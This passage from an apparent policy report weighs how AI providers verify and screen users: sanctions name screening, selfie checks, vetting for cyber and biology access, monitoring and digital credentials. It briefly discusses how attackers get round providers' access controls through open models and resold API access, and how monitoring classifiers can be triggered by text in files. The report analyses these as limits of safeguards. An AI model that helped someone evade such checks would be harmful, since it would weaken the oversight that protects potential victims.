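A birth date clears most of these people if somebody checks it. KPBS (2007) reported that a business treated a man of Syrian descent named Kubbany as a match even though his birth date differed from the listed person's. A civil rights group had documented at least 12 such cases, in which Americans couldn't get home loans, car rentals, health insurance or, in one case, a treadmill. Many shared only part of a name with someone on the list. The group's report, *The OFAC List* (Sinnar, 2007), criticized the lack of any requirement for businesses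 to train their staff or hear complaints.

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI applicants who match a listed name. If it is 1%, as assumed earlier, the provider in the scenario gets 100,000 name matches a month. If two people have a one in 7,300 chance of sharing a birth date, about 14 unlisted applicants a month would match on both name and birth date. If the list gave only a year of birth, about 5,000 would match.

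A provider can't require an exact date match, though, because lists and application forms contain mistakes. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested a policy that tolerates a swapped day and month, a year that is off by one, or one wrong digit in the day. This policy accepts about 14 dates instead of one, which would leave roughly 190 unlisted applicants flagged each month. If most of the 100 listed applicants used their own names, about a third of the flags would be right, compared with one in 1,000 for the face search with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million.

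Real screening probably does much worse than this. Persona's chief executive put its false hits at over 99%. Screeners often lack a birth date, and OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) notes that sanctions screeners may have only a name and perhaps a country. Even with a birth date, screening can flag the wrong person. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes air passengers whom the government's screening treated as high risk because they had a similar name and birth date to a listed person.

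Name screening misses some people because their names can be spelled in several ways. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers and screened them against the British and EU sanctions lists. Some were listed people whose names Huyut had changed in ways a Turkish bank might encounter, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". The first screen used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are. A second version added embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers and also allow comparison with the name in its original script.

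| How the listed person's name appeared | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Looser matching would find more of these people but also flag more innocent ones. Language models may improve the trade-off. In Huyut's test, three of them sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a rule that could clear people only by birth date. The models could recognise that two similar surnames were different names, but they also cleared about 2% of the listed people. The rule missed none once Huyut excluded 21 listed people whose birth dates had been entered incorrectly in the test by mistake. It would be sensible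 to have ordinary software compare the dates and a language model judge the names, though Huyut didn't test that combination.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) provides a much larger test, with 756,000 pairs of records that analysts had labelled. Simple rules got 91.3% right and the best language models 98 to 99%. The rules too often matched records of different people, while the models made mistakes on names written in different scripts. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, found 92% fewer false positives with language models than with the best fuzzy matching, but they compared organisations' names and addresses, so their result may not hold for people.

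Name screening also has error rates that differ between demographic groups. Muhammed, Abdul, Diaz and Lopez are among the common names on the American list, according to KPBS, so people with those names get more false hits. The software most often misses listed people whose names come from Arabic or Russian. None of these sources measures false hits by group.

### Comparing a selfie with a document

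The length of a watchlist makes no difference to a one-to-one check. A false match can happen only when somebody presents another person's document. If 10,000 applicants a month each presented a random stranger's passport, software with an FMR of one in a million would wrongly pass about one of them every eight years. Even at an FMR of one in 10,000, it would pass only about one a month. A provider can therefore use a much looser threshold for a one-to-one check than for a search of 10,000 faces.

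These checks need the looser threshold because most of their errors reject the rightful holder. The best evidence comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies technology and other services to federal agencies. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,991 people who used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and themselves, once for each of five vendors. The study gives the vendors animal names.

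| Vendor | Rightful holders rejected | Rejections a month in the scenario | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 1.05 million | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 1.43 million | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 1.46 million | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 1.58 million | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
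| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 5.31 million | None reported |

Even the best vendor would wrongly reject ten times as many people as the face search flagged in the base case. Most of these rejections should be easier to fix, since the applicant can take another photograph. If attempts were independent, about 11,600 people a month would fail Marmot's check three times in a row. But someone with a scratched licence or an old phone is likely to keep failing, so the true number is between 11,600 and 1.05 million. The study can't narrow this range because its participants didn't learn whether they had passed and so had no reason to retry.

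"None" in the last column is also compatible with differences between groups. The researchers called a vendor equitable if every group's rate fell within a margin around the vendor's average. For Marmot, the margin was 4.5 percentage points, so Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still been called equitable.

Face matching probably didn't cause most of the rejections. The study counted a failure at any step, including the photograph, the document check and the liveness test. At American airports, where travellers use a dedicated machine, a test with more than 1,600 volunteers found that both face capture and face matching worked over 99% of the time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The figure for Black volunteers was 98%. GSA said it had yet to analyse which step rejects the most people. A provider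 should record where people fail in its own check, because a better face algorithm won't help those rejected at another step, for example because their camera can't focus on a passport.

Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, so the real rejection rates may be higher. They also didn't report how often the vendors accepted fraudulent documents, so the results wouldn't show whether a vendor had a low rejection rate because it accepted almost anything.

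All the participants had an identity card to photograph, but the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a document that the vendor doesn't accept. In Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts expected OpenAI to require ID from "permitted countries". If 2% (an invented figure) of the applicants in the scenario had no acceptable document, the provider would turn away 200,000 people a month, twice as many as the face search wrongly flags. Changing the threshold or allowing retries would not help these applicants, who would need another route, such as confirmation from an employer or a university.

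A document check gives the provider a more reliable name and birth date to screen against a watchlist. The check itself doesn't look for listed people, so anyone on a watchlist who presents his own passport should pass.

### Vetting people who want high-risk capabilities

Few of the 10 million applicants want help with computer security or virology. A provider can open its ordinary service to everyone and vet only those who ask for the riskier capabilities. If one applicant in 1,000 asked, even a face search with an FMR of one in a million would produce about 100 false flags a month instead of 99,500, and one reviewer could examine them all.

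OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak Access, has two tiers. An individual needs a paid plan, a hardware security key and a successful identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the identity check covers a government ID, bank-style "know your customer" screening, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

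For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. A separate scheme offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. This information bears much more directly on the danger than a resemblance to a listed face, because a laboratory's safety record is some evidence of how it will use a model.

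A wrongful refusal also does less harm here, because the applicant keeps ordinary access. It can still be serious for a researcher whose work the ordinary models block, and OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate biologists. Independent researchers and small laboratories probably find it hardest to qualify, as do people in regions where a programme isn't available. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it refuses or who they are.

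Vetting, like a face search, needs a good appeals process. OpenAI tells Daybreak applicants that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks involved. In 2026, OpenAI fixed a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and apologised for the disruption. It asked those users to apply again but didn't promise to restore their access.

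### Monitoring how people use their accounts

A provider can also judge people by monitoring what they do after they sign up. Monitoring can catch a dangerous person who is not on a watchlist, and it can allow a listed person to keep using the system for harmless tasks. In a 2025 IT Brew article that treated OpenAI's ID check as a first step, the analyst Avivah Litan said that today's threats call for profiling users.

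Providers usually start with a classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories such as "cyber". Its errors also multiply, but with the number of requests rather than the number of listed faces. In a hypothetical system where 10 million users each made 100 requests a month, a classifier that wrongly flagged one request in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false flags a month. The heaviest users and people whose legitimate work resembles misuse would receive the most flags.

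Sebastian van de Meer, a German computer security blogger, ran into such a classifier in September 2026 while working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model's safeguards cut off an answer, and a weaker model took over. According to the on-screen message, the safeguards could sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. An Anthropic help page cited in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) states that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a flag. Van de Meer applied to the verification programme the same day.

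His interruption shows why a false flag in monitoring can do little harm. He lost one answer and could retry or edit his request, whereas an applicant whom a watchlist search wrongly flags may lose the whole service. Monitoring errors do more harm if the provider bans accounts over flags it hasn't checked.

Monitoring collects more revealing data than a selfie does, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept more monitoring in exchange for Claude without its filters. Monitoring also has limited reach, since Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. None of these sources gives rates of false flags or missed misuse for an AI provider's monitoring, or a breakdown by group.

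### Digital credentials

With a digital credential, an applicant can prove one fact about herself without sending her passport or her face to the AI provider. A government or a bank checks her identity once and puts a set of signed statements on her phone, such as "over 18" and "lives in Spain". When the provider asks whether she is an adult, the phone sends only the "over 18" statement and its signature. The provider checks the signature with the issuer's public key, a number that anyone can look up. A signature is either valid or not, so there is no similarity score and no threshold to set.

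Some American states already issue digital driving licences, and a 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet.

Proof of age is the easiest use for a credential, which could replace the selfies in OpenAI's age checks. A credential could also help keep banned users from returning, which is the best argument for searching faces. Some designs let the phone produce a different permanent code for each company. The AI provider would store the code of everyone it bans and refuse that code later. A banned user's twin or lookalike would have a different code, and other companies couldn't use the banned user's code to track them. This works only if issuers give each person only one credential, or at least only one that the provider will accept.

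A credential can't easily prove that someone is not on a watchlist. The issuer would have to screen her name again whenever the list changed, and would get the same false hits as anyone else. Many issuers will also compare a selfie with a document before issuing a credential, so an applicant would still risk a wrong result, though only once instead of at every company. She would also need a suitable phone and an issuer that the provider trusts, which again excludes many people who have no accepted documents.

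### Comparing faces only after a name match

Screening names first cuts the scenario's face comparisons a millionfold, to the 100,000 a month given earlier. The name screen removes 99% of applicants, and the provider then compares each remaining applicant with one listed photograph instead of 10,000. If names were so common that each of these applicants matched 20 listed people, the total would rise to 2 million, still 50,000 times fewer than in a full search. If the provider also checked birth dates before faces, it would compare fewer than 300 pairs a month, about 100 of them involving people who are on the list.

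With 100,000 comparisons a month and an FMR of one in a million, the provider could expect one false match every ten months. People who share a name tend to look more alike than random strangers, but even if they were 100 times as likely to match, there would be only 10 false matches a month.

Requiring a listed person to match on both face and name increases misses. If the face comparison misses 5%, as in the scenario, and the name screen performs as it did in Huyut's test without embeddings, the two steps together would miss 14% of listed people with Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling and 34% of those with Arabic-origin names. They would also miss nearly every listed person who applied under another name.

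A provider worried about those people could search every face as well as screening names, but this would catch fewer additional people than the 95 correct flags in the base case suggest. If 90 of the 100 listed applicants used their own names and the name screen found them all, the face search could catch at most 10 more, and it would produce more than 10,000 false flags for each one it caught.

Providers can also use monitoring to decide whom to verify, which is roughly how Anthropic's spokesperson described its ID checks. If a provider with 10 million users flagged one account in 1,000 and asked only those 10,000 users for a document and a selfie, a check as accurate as Marmot's would wrongly reject about 1,050 of them at the first attempt, compared with 1.05 million if it checked everyone.

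### The options side by side

The table gives a monthly figure for the scenario wherever evidence or an earlier assumption allows one. An empty cell means the sources give no figure.

| Method | Unlisted people flagged or refused | Listed people missed | Group differences | Data collected | Misuse addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search of every applicant, FMR of one in a million | 99,500 before review | 5 of 100, assumed | Up to 200-fold in NIST's highlighted results | A selfie from everyone, photographs of listed people | Access by known people, even under another name |
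| Name and birth-date screening | About 190 before review, if 1% match a listed name and all dates are complete | 0 to 31% of those using their own names, depending on spelling, in Huyut's test | | Name, birth date, often country | Access by people under sanctions |
| Document and selfie check | 1.05 million at the first attempt, with the best vendor in the GSA study | | One of five vendors rejected more Black people | Identity document, selfie | False or borrowed identities |
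| Vetting for high-risk capabilities | | | | Identity, organisation, planned use | Dangerous use of the strongest models |
| Monitoring of accounts | | | | Requests, files and answers | Harmful use by anyone |
| Digital credential | | | | One signed fact | Under-age use, returning banned users |
| Face comparison after a name match | Up to about 10 before review, if the pairs are 100 times as likely to match as strangers | 5 to 34% of those using their own names | | Name for everyone, selfie after a match | Access by people under sanctions |

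The empty cells in the table shouldn't count in a method's favour. NIST has measured face search for years, so the faults of face search are easy to see, while nobody outside the companies can say how many biologists the vetting programmes turn away. A provider would be making a mistake if it replaced face search with vetting because face search had a high error rate and vetting had no published rate.

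### Whether identity gates prevent misuse

All the methods that check identity assume that refusing access to the wrong people will prevent harm. There is now some evidence against this. In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), they said that attackers were combining automated tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

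An open model runs on whatever computer its user chooses, so its developer can't check a passport at sign-up. When access is resold, the person using the model is not the person who passed the check. In either case, even a perfect face search by one provider would leave the attacker with an alternative. If four in five of the listed applicants caught by the search went elsewhere, only 19 of the 95 correct flags in the base case would keep anyone away from a capable model, with about 5,200 false flags for each of those 19.

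Open alternatives have also improved. By July 2026, open models were approaching the cyber abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). An evaluation cited in a Lawfare article compared the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 with American models released only weeks or a couple of months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but less capable at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

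That last difference is a reason to keep some gates. If the strongest closed models can still do things that open ones can't, gating those abilities delays attackers until the open models catch up and gives defenders time to fix their systems. The benefit would be greatest just after a release and would shrink over the following months. The difference also supports gating particular capabilities more than gating ordinary chat, which already has many substitutes.

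The NCSC's report can't show that gates fail, because the agency sees the attacks that happened but not those that people gave up on. Axios's researchers listed restricted access and high costs among the barriers that had kept criminals from adopting AI, which suggests that the restrictions had some effect while they lasted. In a fuller account, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC officials also stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Better security on the victims' systems would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

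Access controls can hinder a determined attacker even when they don't keep him out. If he has to pay a reseller or set up a weaker model himself, he spends money and time that he would otherwise spend on the attack. Casual abusers may not bother to get around the controls. They may also behave better if the provider knows their names, or if they can't quickly open new accounts after a ban.

A verified identity also helps investigators after an attack. If they trace harmful requests to an account, they can ask the provider who opened it, and they have someone to question even if that person only resold the access. Forrester's analysts saw a related advantage in OpenAI's organisation check, which ties each developer to a single client organisation and so makes the organisations easier to vet. A document check provides all of these benefits. Searching the selfie against a watchlist adds to them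 only when a listed person has obtained a convincing document in another name, or when a banned user comes back with one.
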